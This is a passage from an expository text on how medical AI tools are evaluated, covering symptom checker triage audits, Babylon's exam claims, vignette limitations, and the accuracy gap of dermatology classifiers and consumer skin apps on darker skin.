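In *The quality of diagnosis and triage advice*, Hill, Sim and Mills (2020) repeated the exercise in Australia with 36 checkers. They adapted 30 of Semigran's vignettes and added 18, including some about Australian illnesses. The programs named the correct diagnosis first in 36% of tests and gave correct triage advice in 49%. One program recommended staying at home in a vignette about acute liver failure. Programs whose developers claimed to use artificial intelligence were better at diagnosis than the others (46% against 32%) but hardly better at triage (52% against 48%).

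The test had changed between the two studies, so the fall from 57% to 49% doesn't show that the checkers had become worse. Hill and colleagues divided urgency into four levels instead of three, which leaves more ways to be wrong. They also changed the correct answer for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, which Semigran and colleagues had classed as an emergency. By 2020 newer anticoagulant drugs had made it merely urgent, so a program that still gave the 2015 answer was over-triaging.

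The Australian audit found one clear case of distribution shift. Foreign checkers did not include Ross River virus, an infection that occurs in Australia, so they could not have diagnosed it however well they performed in their own countries.

*How accurate are digital symptom assessment apps for suggesting conditions* (Gilbert, Mehl and colleagues, 2020) compared eight apps with seven general practitioners on 200 vignettes. Most of the researchers worked for Ada Health, whose app did best of the eight. Ada's top three suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 70.5% of cases, compared with 43% for the next best app and 82% for the doctors. As a precaution, doctors with no ties to Ada typed in the cases and a separate panel set the correct level of urgency, but two Ada employees helped to write most of the vignettes. *Does an App a Day Keep the Doctor Away?* records that Ada's website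 has since called the product "the most accurate symptom assessment app".

For triage, Gilbert and colleagues mainly measured the share of advice that was "safe", meaning correct, too urgent, or at most one level too low on a six-level scale. An app could therefore tell someone who needed an emergency department to see a family doctor within four hours, and the advice would still count as safe. An app that always advised calling an ambulance would have scored 100%. Ada and the doctors both scored 97%, and the seven apps that gave overall urgency advice averaged 90%.

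A later review reported that 90% as accuracy. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) covered ten studies and gave a range for triage accuracy of 48.8% to 90.1%. The upper figure is Gilbert and colleagues' average for safe advice. Without it, the highest result in the review is 66.7%, from a test of eye complaints. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) lists Gilbert and colleagues' study at 25.9%, presumably because it counted only advice at exactly the right level. Depending on the review, a reader could take the same experiment for the best result in the field or the worst.

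*Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, a Berlin study, provided the cleanest test of progress. It ran Semigran's 45 vignettes through 22 checkers in 2020 and scored the results against the original answers. The median checker was right in 55.8% of cases, compared with 59.1% in 2015. Among the eight programs in both audits, the median rose slightly, from 55.9% to 58.3%.

| Audit | Programs giving triage advice | Vignettes | Levels of urgency | Correct triage | Correct diagnosis first |
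|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semigran and colleagues | 15 | 45 | 3 | 57% | 34% |
| Hill and colleagues | 19 | 48 | 4 | 49% | 36% |
| Gilbert and colleagues | 7 | 200 | 6 | 26% (90% "safe") | 26% |
| *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* | 22 | 45 | 3 | 56% (median) | 46% (median) |

The total in Berlin stayed stable, but the kind of error changed greatly. The median checker recognized 86% of the emergencies in 2015 but only 52% in 2020, while its specificity for emergencies rose from 82% to 93%. Checkers that could recommend self-care sent 18% of self-care cases to emergency care in 2015 and 3% in 2020. The checkers still advised seeing a doctor in most of the emergencies they missed, and advised staying at home in only about 7% of them. But waiting until next week for an appointment is dangerous for a patient with a blood clot in the lung.

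This change seems to come mostly from a higher threshold for calling a case urgent, perhaps because developers had heard complaints that checkers sent too many people to hospital. Distribution shift can't explain it, since the cases were the same. The choice of programs may account for part of it, because only eight of the 15 from 2015 were still available. The scoring also changed for three apps that give different advice for different diagnoses. The Berlin researchers used the advice for the first diagnosis listed, whereas Semigran and colleagues had used the most urgent advice.

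Triage accuracy did not improve between 2015 and 2020. Diagnosis may have improved, since the median share of correct first suggestions rose from 36% to 46% in the Berlin test. But Hill and colleagues found no such gain, and developers could have tuned their programs to the vignettes, which had been public since 2015. Even when programs named the right condition first, they gave the wrong level of urgency 38% of the time in both 2015 and 2020.

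### Babylon and the doctors' exam

In June 2018 Babylon, a London company that sold video appointments as well as a symptom checker, announced that its software had scored 81% on questions modelled on the exam that British doctors take to become general practitioners. The average pass mark over the previous five years had been 72%. The Royal College of General Practitioners, which sets the exam, does not publish past papers, so Babylon had assembled its test from sample questions and other public material. The college rejected the idea that such a score made the software equal to a doctor.

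An exam question is an extreme kind of vignette because it contains all the facts needed for the answer and usually has only one correct answer. A doctor who passes the exam has also had years of practice in getting such facts from patients. Babylon's score showed that its software could handle well-written questions.

The company also published a comparison with seven doctors on 100 vignettes, in which its software did about as well as they did. Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong criticized this test in *The Lancet* later that year. They pointed out that doctors had entered the cases, although the app was for lay users. They also noted that Babylon had not tested whether the differences were statistically significant, and that one doctor's poor results had pulled down the human average. They concluded that the software might do considerably worse than doctors in realistic conditions.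 Nobody had yet measured how its performance changed outside the test cases.

In a competitor's test by Gilbert and colleagues, Babylon put the correct diagnosis among its first three suggestions in 32% of cases. But Babylon offered suggestions for just over half of the vignettes, and the test counted a case without a suggestion as a failure. When Babylon did offer suggestions, the first three included the correct diagnosis about 62% of the time, which is closer to Ada's 71%.

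Wallace and colleagues also mention press reports that the app had mistaken heart attacks for panic attacks and had given different advice to people with the same symptoms but different characteristics. Different advice is sometimes justified, because chest pain and breathlessness are more likely to mean a heart attack at 85 than at 20, and a program that works with probabilities should account for that. But an unlikely heart attack may still be worth ruling out, so a program that estimates the probability correctly can still triage badly if its threshold for alarm is too high.

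By 2021 Babylon reportedly covered 4.3 million people, and that year it listed on the New York Stock Exchange at a value of about $4 billion. It collapsed in August 2023 after heavy losses. Its American business closed, and administrators sold the British one to eMed. As a result, outsiders can no longer repeat the tests on the versions of the symptom checker that people used, though the collapse itself is little evidence of how accurate those versions were.

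### How vignettes differ from what users type

One of Semigran's vignettes describes a 30-year-old man with a painful, swollen eye. It notes tenderness and redness at a precise spot on the lower eyelid and an otherwise normal physical examination, whereas the man at home would know that his eye hurt. Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024) use this example in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* to show how much the standard cases differ from what users know and how they would describe it. Another vignette, about a woman with chronic lung disease, mentions purulent sputum and bronchodilator therapy.

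Vignettes also tend to describe unusually typical cases. Their writers start from a diagnosis and describe a patient who has it, often with the help of a textbook, so the symptoms fit the diagnosis. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that their patients had no other illnesses to complicate the diagnosis. The checkers in their audit named the correct condition first in only 4% of tests when it was uncommon, compared with 42% when it was common.

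Emergencies make up a third of the cases in Semigran's test set and 27% of those in Hill's, probably a far higher share than among actual users. Hill and colleagues cite a British study in which a checker directed 20% of its users to the emergency number or an emergency department. Most checkers of that time erred towards caution, so the share of users with a real emergency was presumably smaller.

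In the terms used earlier for skin images, the medical wording is a form of acquisition shift and the surplus of emergencies is a prevalence shift. The prevalence shift is easy to correct by reweighting the results for each level of urgency, as in the example with 5% emergencies, but no calculation can correct for the wording.

A symptom checker's results also depend on how the user enters the symptoms. One American checker in Hill's audit found no possible cause for the combination of chest pain, sweating and breathlessness, the core signs of a heart attack. When the researcher entered chest pain alone, it produced 51 diagnoses, with heart attack second. A user who followed the program's prompts to add more symptoms would have got the worse answer. Laypeople also often enter the same case differently from one another. András Meczner, of the symptom checker company Healthily, notes that vignette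 studies have few testers, so a score may partly reflect who entered the cases.

Gilbert and colleagues had doctors enter the cases because laypeople are less reliable at it. This is partly reasonable, since a healthy volunteer acting out an unfamiliar illness is a poor stand-in for a patient who has it. But using doctors excludes users' mistakes from the result, and those mistakes are part of how the apps are used at home.

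Even the answers marked as correct are open to dispute. El-Osta and colleagues (2022), in *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes*, tested three checkers on 139 vignettes from the Royal College of General Practitioners and had three other doctors set the correct answers again. Imperial College London's summary, *Clinical vignettes in benchmarking the performance of online symptom checkers*, calls vignettes largely unsuitable as a benchmark because a new panel can change the right diagnosis or level of urgency. Healthily, which makes one of the three checkers, funded the study but had no role in its design or analysis. A company with a mediocre score would welcome that conclusion, but the thrombosis case shows that the problem is real.

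Researchers have kept using the old cases. *Evaluating the use of red flags by online symptom checkers* (2025) took 90% of its 51 vignettes from earlier audits. Ada recognized 13 of the 14 emergencies among them, which is a good result if Ada's developers had not worked with the same cases. The 2026 dispute over ChatGPT Health's emergency advice also centred on vignettes.

### Cases from real people

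Because of these differences, checkers might do worse on real complaints. Two studies at least partly test this, and their results conflict.

In Gilbert and colleagues' set, 64 of the 200 vignettes came from transcripts of real calls to NHS Direct, a British telephone service, and the team wrote the other 136. Every app gave appropriate urgency advice more often on the team's own cases than on those from real calls, with the same app version and method of entry used for both. The doctors also did worse on the cases from real calls, putting the correct diagnosis first 15 percentage points less often, so those cases were probably harder or more ambiguous for anyone. They also included about twice the share of heart and circulation problems. There is little sign that the apps' lower accuracy on the more realistic cases was a weakness specific to software built on tidy ones.

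Kopka and colleagues' 2024 study took its cases from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people describe their symptoms and doctors reply. From 8,794 posts made over two weeks in June 2023, the researchers drew 45 at random, with quotas so that the mix of complaints matched what people enter into symptom checkers. They changed only the spelling and units. Two doctors independently judged how urgent each case was, then settled their disagreements. Two graduate students entered the posts into the checkers, and 202 laypeople judged the posts unaided.

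Symptom checkers, laypeople and large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were all more accurate on the forum posts than on Semigran's vignettes. Their odds of a correct answer were between 1.5 and 2 times as high. For a checker that was right on 56% of the vignettes, odds 1.5 times as high would mean being right on about 66% of the posts. The ranking of the best checkers and LLMs also changed, which makes vignette scores a less reliable basis for choosing an app.

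The symptom checkers' results on the two sets of cases aren't directly comparable, because the figures for the old vignettes came from the 2020 audit and those for the new cases from late 2023 and early 2024. The apps could have improved in between. But laypeople also did better on the forum posts, which app improvements can't explain. The most likely explanation is that the posts were easier to judge, perhaps because many of them called for an ordinary appointment, the level of care at which laypeople and LLMs do best. The researchers had also excluded posts with too little detail, and people with crushing chest pain don't usually write to a forum. So the posts don't fully represent real cases either, although they are probably more representative than the old vignettes.

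### Laypeople without an app

A checker that is right 56% of the time may still be useful if its users would otherwise be right less often. Schmieding, Mörgeli and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons*, asked 91 people without medical training to judge all 45 of Semigran's vignettes. The median participant recognized 73% of the emergencies, compared with 52% for the median checker in the 2020 audit, and correctly judged 90% of the other cases not to be emergencies. Participants identified 90% of the cases that required professional care but only 47% of those that did not.

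Four of the 22 checkers beat the median layperson on every measure of judging whether a case was an emergency, and five did so for judging whether it needed professional care at all, but none did both. An app could therefore help with one decision and mislead on the other, and a user has no easy way to know which decision it helps with.

The 2025 review by Kopka and colleagues collected 19 studies of symptom checkers, LLMs and laypeople. Average accuracy ranged from 47% to 62% in studies of laypeople and from 58% to 70% in studies of LLMs. Individual symptom checkers ranged from 11.5% to 90%, and Symptomate alone scored from 11.5% to 78% depending on the study.

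| Urgency of the case | Symptom checkers | LLMs | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 75% | 67% | 68% |
| Non-emergency | 70% | 94% | 71% |
| Self-care | 42% | 11% | 36% |

The averages in each column come from different studies with different cases, so small gaps between them mean little. The only striking difference is that the LLMs almost never recommended self-care and advised seeing a doctor in nearly every case. The LLMs tested were from GPT-4's generation or earlier, and much stronger models have since replaced them. No study had patients describe their own symptoms to the LLMs.

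The laypeople had an advantage in most of these tests, since they read a clear summary while feeling well. Someone who is frightened or in pain may judge differently. An app that is more accurate than its user still helps only if the user follows its advice, and later studies measured directly whether users did.

### Patients who entered their own symptoms

Only three of the 14 studies of checkers in the 2025 review had patients enter their own symptoms. Chan and colleagues ran the one most favourable to the software, recruiting 581 patients at emergency departments and family practices. The patients used a prototype the researchers had built, and also judged for themselves where they should seek care. According to *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*, the prototype was right in 73% of cases and the patients in 58%. Both were tested on the same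 real complaints, so a difference in cases can't explain the gap. The developers were testing their own product, though, and the result doesn't carry over to other companies' checkers.

*Self-triage for acute primary care via a smartphone application* (Verzantvoort, Teunis and colleagues, 2018) came closest to testing ordinary use. It studied people who had chosen to consult a Dutch app called "Should I see a doctor?" outside surgery hours, and compared the app's advice with a triage nurse's judgement for 126 of them. The app advised self-care in 74% of the cases that the nurse considered suitable for it, against 33% in Semigran's audit. But this app only had to determine whether the person should contact a doctor, which is easier than choosing among three levels of urgency. The nurse also spoke to some users hours later, when their symptoms could have changed, and nobody examined the users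 to check the nurse's judgement.

Hill and colleagues report that in a British primary care clinic, a self-assessment tool recommended more urgent care than the general practitioner in 56% of cases and less urgent care in 5%. Chambers and colleagues mention a study at a student health centre in which a symptom checker's classification agreed closely with the clinicians' diagnoses. That study had only 59 participants, all of whom went on to be treated there, and students tend to be young and healthy.

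In *Comparison of Two Symptom Checkers (Ada and Symptoma) in the Emergency Department*, Knitza and colleagues (2024) had 437 emergency patients use both apps. The apps' diagnoses were much less accurate than the clinicians' diagnoses at discharge, as expected, since the clinicians had examined the patients and could order tests. Symptoma also gave wrong diagnoses a higher average probability (79%) than correct ones (75%), so its stated confidence didn't help distinguish them. Although 88% of the patients rated Ada as easy to use, 26% asked the staff for help with it. Tests in which researchers type in vignettes don't reveal this need for help, which someone alone at home can't get.

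Patients in a waiting room have already decided to seek care, so these samples include few people who should have stayed at home and nobody who stayed at home when they needed care. The samples are better than vignettes for testing how patients describe symptoms, but worse for testing whether an app can safely tell someone not to seek care.

In *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*, emergency patients used Ada themselves, and the app's triage accuracy was close to its score on vignettes. The change of setting may not have reduced accuracy, or clumsier typing may have lowered the score while an easier mix of cases raised it. Distinguishing these explanations would require a study in which patients enter their own complaints and a researcher then enters a doctor's summary of the same complaints into the same version of the app. Because the illnesses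 would be identical, any difference in accuracy would come from the wording and typing.

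## Accuracy on darker skin, 2018 to 2026

A skin cancer classifier trained on photographs of light skin may be less accurate on dark skin. Dermatologists have warned of this since at least 2018, and researchers have since measured such a gap in several algorithms. But they have rarely tested the apps that the public uses, so the claim that those apps are less accurate on dark skin is partly inferred from related software.

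### How a gap can arise

The most obvious cause is a shortage of images of darker skin. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* reports that most public collections of skin images show mainly light skin or don't record skin type, and that one check found skin-type labels on only 2.1% of images. Without labels, a developer can't measure accuracy on dark skin. A shortage of images of light skin causes problems too. The same review mentions an algorithm trained mainly on East Asian patients that did poorly on White Americans.

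Diseases also look different on dark skin. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Lyme disease, whose bull's-eye rash is red or pink on light skin but can be brown, black, purple or off-white on darker skin. Atopic dermatitis, a common form of eczema, tends to be red on light skin and purple on dark skin. Cameras may add to the difficulty, because redness is hard to capture on dark skin and colour balancing can distort it.

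Skin cancer is less common in people with dark skin, so an app's alarm is less likely to be right for them. A larger share of their melanomas also appear on the palms, on the soles or under the nails, areas that SkinVision's 2019 database left out.

Faulty training labels are a separate problem from these forms of distribution shift. Many developers train classifiers on diagnoses that dermatologists made from a photograph, without a biopsy. If dermatologists overlook more cancers on dark skin, the classifier learns to overlook them too, and adding more pictures with the same kind of label won't help. A test scored against such labels would also count the classifier's misses as correct.

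### What the Fitzpatrick scale measures

Most studies of this problem sort patients by Fitzpatrick type, which records how skin reacts to the sun, but two people whose skin looks alike can react differently. The original scale has four types for white skin and one each for brown and black, so it makes few distinctions among the people these studies are most concerned about. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes that researchers have questioned the scale's validity and repeatability as a measure of skin tone.

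People often estimate skin type from a photograph, so the estimate depends on the lighting. Groh's team hired online workers to do this and had dermatologists correct the results. Determining skin type by examination is more reliable, but the type is still only a rough measure of skin tone.

### The Diverse Dermatology Images test

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, measured the gap on lesions with a biopsy result. They searched Stanford's records from 2010 to 2020 for Black, Hispanic or Latino patients with a biopsied lesion. Clinic staff had photographed each lesion from about six inches away, usually with a smartphone. Two dermatologists confirmed each patient's Fitzpatrick skin type from the clinical notes and pictures.

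For each lesion on type V or VI skin, the team looked for one on type I or II skin with the same diagnosis. The two patients had to be of the same sex and within ten years of each other in age, and the diagnoses had to date from the same three-year period so that the phone cameras were comparable. When the team found no such match, they accepted a lesion with a similar diagnosis that kept the same balance of cancers and harmless lesions.

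The finished set, Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), contains 656 pictures. Of these, 208 show skin types I and II, including 49 cancers, and 207 show types V and VI, including 48 cancers. The other 241 show types III and IV, which the team did not match. Picture quality did not differ significantly between the lightest and darkest groups.

Daneshjou and colleagues ran three algorithms on the set. ModelDerm is a Korean system that anyone can use on the web. DeepDerm is the team's re-creation of a well-known classifier from 2017. HAM10000 is named after its training set of 10,015 dermoscopic images, which are taken through a magnifier held against the skin. Three dermatologists judged the same photographs. The figures below are AUCs, and the last two columns leave out uncommon diseases.

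| | Original test data | All of DDI | Types I–II | Types V–VI | I–II, common diseases | V–VI, common diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| HAM10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Dermatologists | not tested | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

On types V and VI, DeepDerm did no better than guessing, and the other two algorithms did only slightly better.

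### The overall fall and the skin-tone gap

Skin tone explains only part of the drop from the original results. AUCs were 0.20 to 0.30 below the original figures for the lightest group (types I and II), and a further 0.09 to 0.15 lower for the darkest. The algorithms would therefore have done badly on this set even if every patient had been light-skinned, although Daneshjou and colleagues describe the overall drop as a consequence of the skin-tone gap.

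For DeepDerm and HAM10000, the test was a matched comparison, so the overall fall is good evidence of distribution shift. The fall has several likely causes. The algorithms were trained mostly on common cancers, and removing uncommon diseases from the test raised all three AUCs, to between 0.64 and 0.74. HAM10000's training data included no ordinary photographs, an acquisition shift that wouldn't affect an app trained on phone pictures. DeepDerm did worse on pictures with rulers or skin markings, but these were rarer on dark skin, so they don't explain its skin-tone gap. The harmless lesions were also unusually hard to classify, as in any set of biopsied lesions. The dermatologists' AUC of 0.72 suggests the photographs would have been difficult for anyone.

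Other studies found large drops in accuracy without examining skin tone. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites the best algorithm in a 2019 international contest, whose balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each diagnosis) dropped from 82.0% on familiar data to 58.8% on images chosen to reflect clinical variety. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2024), which used 2,500 cases from Stanford's online consultations, attributes much of the drop in accuracy between clinical settings to differences in the mix of conditions.

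The mix of conditions also makes the skin-tone gap harder to interpret. The matching balanced the number of cancers in the two groups, but not the kinds. On types I and II, 42 of the 49 cancers were common ones such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma. On types V and VI, only 16 of the 48 were common, and the rest were diseases such as Kaposi sarcoma and mycosis fungoides, a lymphoma of the skin. An algorithm that had not been trained on these diseases would do worse on the darker group regardless of skin colour.

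When the team counted only common diseases, the gap disappeared for ModelDerm and the dermatologists but remained for DeepDerm and HAM10000. This fits the training data, since ModelDerm was trained on white and Asian patients and the other two on mostly white patients. But the darker-skin group had only 16 common cancers, and the confidence intervals for light and dark skin overlap for both DeepDerm and HAM10000. The comparison supports a real skin-tone effect but doesn't show how large it is.

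An app with the same AUC for two groups can still be less safe for one of them if its alarm threshold suits the other better. The team kept the thresholds that suited the original data, as a commercial developer might. Across all diseases, ModelDerm flagged 41% of the cancers on skin types I and II but 12% of those on types V and VI. It flagged 25% of harmless lesions on the lighter skin and 11% on the darker, so an alarm on the darker skin was almost uninformative. DeepDerm flagged 69% of the cancers in the lighter group and 23% in the darker one, where it flagged a larger share of harmless lesions than of cancers. HAM10000 rated nearly every lesion harmless in both groups, so its threshold was useless for both.

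Part of the problem is thus a general tendency not to call lesions on dark skin malignant. Even among common diseases, where its AUC was about the same in both groups, ModelDerm caught 45% of the cancers on the lightest skin and 25% (4 of 16) on the darkest. With so few cases, the second figure is very uncertain, but a lower threshold for dark skin might reduce such misses. A lower threshold couldn't help DeepDerm, which hardly distinguished cancers from harmless lesions on dark skin.

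### Faulty labels and fine-tuning

The dermatologists showed the same reluctance. By majority vote, they recognized 84% of the cancers on skin types I and II and 40% of those on types V and VI. (These figures come from the paper's table. Its text gives 72% and 59%, but the reported *p*-value fits only the table.) A developer who relied on their labels would have marked 60% of the cancers on the darkest skin as harmless. Among common cancers, the dermatologists recognized 93% on types I and II and 62% on types V and VI.

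These dermatologists had only a photograph, without a medical history or physical exam. Daneshjou and colleagues make no claim about how well dermatologists do in general. But the photograph-only result is the relevant one for training data, because many developers have dermatologists label images from photographs alone.

The team then fine-tuned DeepDerm and HAM10000, training them further on images from DDI. They could not do this with ModelDerm because they had no access to the model itself. They used 60% of DDI for training, 20% for choosing the best version and 20% for testing, and repeated this with 20 random splits. DeepDerm's AUC rose to 0.72 on types I and II and 0.74 on types V and VI, and HAM10000's rose to 0.74 and 0.77. The skin-tone gap had closed, and both models now did at least as well as the dermatologists, but their AUCs were still far below their original 0.88 and 0.92.

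Daneshjou and colleagues took this as evidence that a lack of diverse training data had caused the gap. They had also retrained DeepDerm on its old data with three methods meant to even out performance between groups, and none had narrowed the gap, which also supports this explanation. However, the DDI images added rare cancers as well as dark skin, so the models may have improved on the darker group partly by learning to recognize those cancers. Each test portion also contained only about ten cancers on dark skin, from the same clinics that supplied the training pictures. The result shows that a few hundred well-labelled local images can help a great deal, but not that the improved models would work at another hospital or on photos people take at home.

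### Doctors with and without AI help

Groh and colleagues tested whether an algorithm that was equally accurate across skin tones would make doctors' accuracy more equal too. They showed photographs of 46 skin diseases, mostly inflammatory ones, to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians from 39 countries. Each doctor could name up to three diagnoses, then saw the algorithm's suggestion and could accept or ignore it.

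Unaided, the dermatologists included the right diagnosis in 38% of cases and the primary care physicians in 19%. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on types V and VI than on types I to IV, although the difference for dermatologists could have been due to chance. Primary care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin. Both groups were also less likely to say they would order a biopsy for cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a potentially fatal cancer, when it appeared on dark skin.

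The light and dark pictures were not matched patient by patient, as the lightest and darkest groups in DDI were, so the dark ones may have been harder to diagnose. The AI's results give some reason to doubt this. It was trained on 31,219 varied images, and on the eight main diseases it was right for 58% of the pictures of dark skin and 56% of those of light skin.

With its help, dermatologists' leading diagnosis for those eight diseases was right in 36% of cases, up from 27%, and primary care physicians' was right in 22%, up from 13%. But the primary care physicians improved more on light skin, which widened the gap between their accuracy on light and dark skin by five points. The dermatologists' gap did not grow significantly. Groh and colleagues suggest that the primary care physicians knew less about which of the AI's suggestions they could rule out on dark skin.

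An algorithm that is equally accurate across skin tones therefore doesn't guarantee equally accurate decisions. The unequal result came from how doctors used the suggestions, not from distribution shift in the algorithm. App users have far less training than these doctors and might have the same difficulty, but the experiment included no laypeople.

### Google's skin tool and what app makers disclose

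In May 2021 Google previewed a web tool that suggests possible skin conditions from a user's photographs. Critics objected that the data behind it included few patients with dark skin. *Towards Realization of Augmented Intelligence in Dermatology* (2021), in a passage that appears to concern Google's system, cites validation data in which fewer than 3% of cases were skin type V and only one was type VI.

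Google presented the tool as a way to look up information, not as a diagnosis. This caution is reasonable but doesn't answer the objection, because people with dark skin could still get worse information. The critics' figures don't show that they did. No one can estimate accuracy from a single case, so data like these leave performance on the darkest skin unknown. Settling the dispute would require testing the tool on enough cases of dark skin with reliable diagnoses.

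Most makers of skin apps disclose less than that. Wongvibulsin, Yan and colleagues found 41 skin apps with AI features in the American app stores in late 2023 (*Current state of dermatology mobile applications with artificial intelligence features*, *JAMA Dermatology*, 2024). AJMC's *AI Dermatology Mobile Apps Have Critical Efficacy, Safety Gaps, Review Says* (2024) reports that 24 of them gave no information about their training or test data and that most of the others described it only vaguely. Five of the 41 had a peer-reviewed publication, but none of the ten that claimed to diagnose conditions did.

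A European review suggests that little has changed. *EADV Review Reveals Gaps in Safety, Privacy, and Validation for Dermatology Apps* (Dermatology Times, 2026) reports that an updated search in May 2026 found 38 apps that use AI to detect skin cancer. Only 21% described including diverse skin tones in their training data, and 13% addressed whether accuracy was comparable across patient groups and devices, which requires much less than publishing the results.

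Very few consumer apps have published accuracy by skin tone. SkinVision has been studied more than most, but there is little evidence of its accuracy on the darkest skin. Its own 2019 study excluded skin types V and VI, and so did *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* (Jahn, Navarini and colleagues, 2022). SkinVision clearly advises people with types IV to VI not to use the app, but this leaves them without a tested alternative.

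### Tests of consumer apps and chatbots

ModelDerm is a partial exception, because the public can use it directly. In *Planet-wide performance of a skin disease AI algorithm validated in Korea*, Han, Cho and colleagues analysed 1.69 million requests to ModelDerm from 228 countries. Cancer was its top suggestion for 2.6% of the requests from North America and 0.9% of those from Africa. Skin cancer is probably rarer among the African users, but an algorithm that missed cancers on dark skin would produce the same pattern. The researchers had no biopsy results for these users and measured sensitivity only on Korean hospital images, so the figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

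Two Indian studies tested consumer apps on clinic patients. *Analyzing the Predictability of an Artificial Intelligence App (Tibot) in the Diagnosis* (Marri, Inamadar and colleagues, 2023) compared Tibot with a dermatologist, and *Efficacy of an Artificial Intelligence App (Aysa) in Dermatological Diagnosis* (Marri, Albadri and colleagues, 2024) studied Aysa. A later summary of the Aysa results gives an F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, of 0.857 for bacterial infections and 0.173 for malignant tumours. The patients had skin types III to V. There was no comparison group of light-skinned patients, so the poor result on tumours can't be attributed to skin tone. If there were few tumours, that alone could have lowered the score.

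That summary comes from *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* (Shah and Agarwal, 2026). Shah and Agarwal ran a more direct test, uploading 102 DDI photographs to three consumer apps and to ChatGPT, which used GPT-4o at the time. Each of the three skin-type groups had 17 cancers and 17 harmless lesions. The table gives the share of cancers each product recognized as malignant.

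| Product | Types I–II | Types III–IV | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 53% | 71% | 53% |
| Rash Detector | 18% | 47% | 35% |
| Rash ID | 47% | 53% | 29% |
| Skin Scanner | 53% | 53% | 47% |
| All four | 43% | 56% | 41% |

The differences between skin types were not statistically significant, but with only 17 cancers per group, the test could have missed a large gap. ChatGPT caught 9 of 17 cancers (53%) on both the lightest and the darkest skin, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 77%. The products named the exact disease in 25% of cases on types I and II and 18% on types V and VI, a difference that could also be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that all four products performed poorly on every skin type, and at least one missed more than half of the cancers on light skin.

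Shah and Agarwal also gave a custom version of ChatGPT the remaining 554 DDI images, and it did no better. This is consistent with the success of fine-tuning in the earlier study, because OpenAI's tools for building a custom chatbot generally give it instructions and reference files without changing the underlying model.

Other chatbot tests did find a gap. Shah and Agarwal cite a 2025 study in which ChatGPT was right 81.2% of the time overall but 20% less accurate for people with skin of colour. They attribute the high overall score to easy cases, since the test included ten melanomas but none of the ordinary moles that resemble them. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) examined SkinGPT-4, a research chatbot for skin disease, and found a difference of 0.10 in diagnostic accuracy between the lightest and darkest skin. One dermatologist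 graded the answers. Developers have since released much stronger general-purpose models than GPT-4o, so these results are a poor guide to the size of the gap in current chatbots.

Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, pooled the evidence on image classifiers and, from six studies, reported an AUC of 0.89 for skin types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI. Their methods allowed them to infer skin type from a study's country, so some of the difference may come from hospitals or cameras. They counted type IV as dark, while Groh and colleagues counted it as light, which makes the two gaps hard to compare. In the same review, the AUC was 0.90 in specialist clinics and 0.81 in smartphone settings, a slightly larger difference than the one between skin types.

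### Photographs taken by the public

Newer datasets may eventually allow better tests. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) lists datasets from sub-Saharan Africa and India, as well as the Skin Condition Image Network. Researchers at Google and Stanford built that dataset from pictures people took of their own skin, and recruited the contributors through web search advertisements.

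Its pictures are more like the ones people take at home for an app than DDI's clinic photographs are. But people who answer an advertisement don't get a biopsy, so the diagnoses come from dermatologists who see only the pictures. For cancer on dark skin, this is the labelling problem that DDI was designed to avoid.

*Validation of a Dermatology-Focused Multimodal Image-and-Data Assistant in Diagnosis and Management* tested the chatbot Claude Sonnet 4 and a specialized system called Dermflow on 87 images from both collections. The images covered 19 conditions and three groups of skin types, an average of fewer than two images per combination. A test this small can reveal a large overall gap in accuracy, but not whether a chatbot misses a particular cancer more often on dark skin.

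## Skin apps in clinics and in a randomized trial, 2020 to 2026

The early audits of skin apps showed little about the photographs users take themselves, and nothing about whether offering people an app helps find more cancers. Researchers have since studied both questions, using more lesions and a randomized trial in the Netherlands.

### Five accuracy studies

Three of the newer accuracy studies tested SkinVision. Erasmus MC, a university hospital in Rotterdam, led a study at several clinics in 2020, published as *Validation of a Market-Approved Artificial Intelligence Mobile Health App for Skin Cancer* (Sangers and colleagues, 2022). Jahn and colleagues tested the app at the University Hospital of Basel in the first half of 2021. Ghent University Hospital in Belgium collected data for the third study from 2021 to 2023, and SkinVision quoted part of the result in its *Response to media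 coverage about the study by UZ Gent*.

The other two studies used different apps. *Assessment of a Smartphone-Based Neural Network Application for the Risk Assessment* (Kränke, Efferl and colleagues, 2025) evaluated SkinScreener, from the Austrian company Medaia, on pictures its users had taken. Han and colleagues combined hospital photographs with requests the public had sent to ModelDerm.

| Study and app | Who chose the lesions | Who took the photos | Version or date | Reference standard | Sensitivity | Specificity |
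|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
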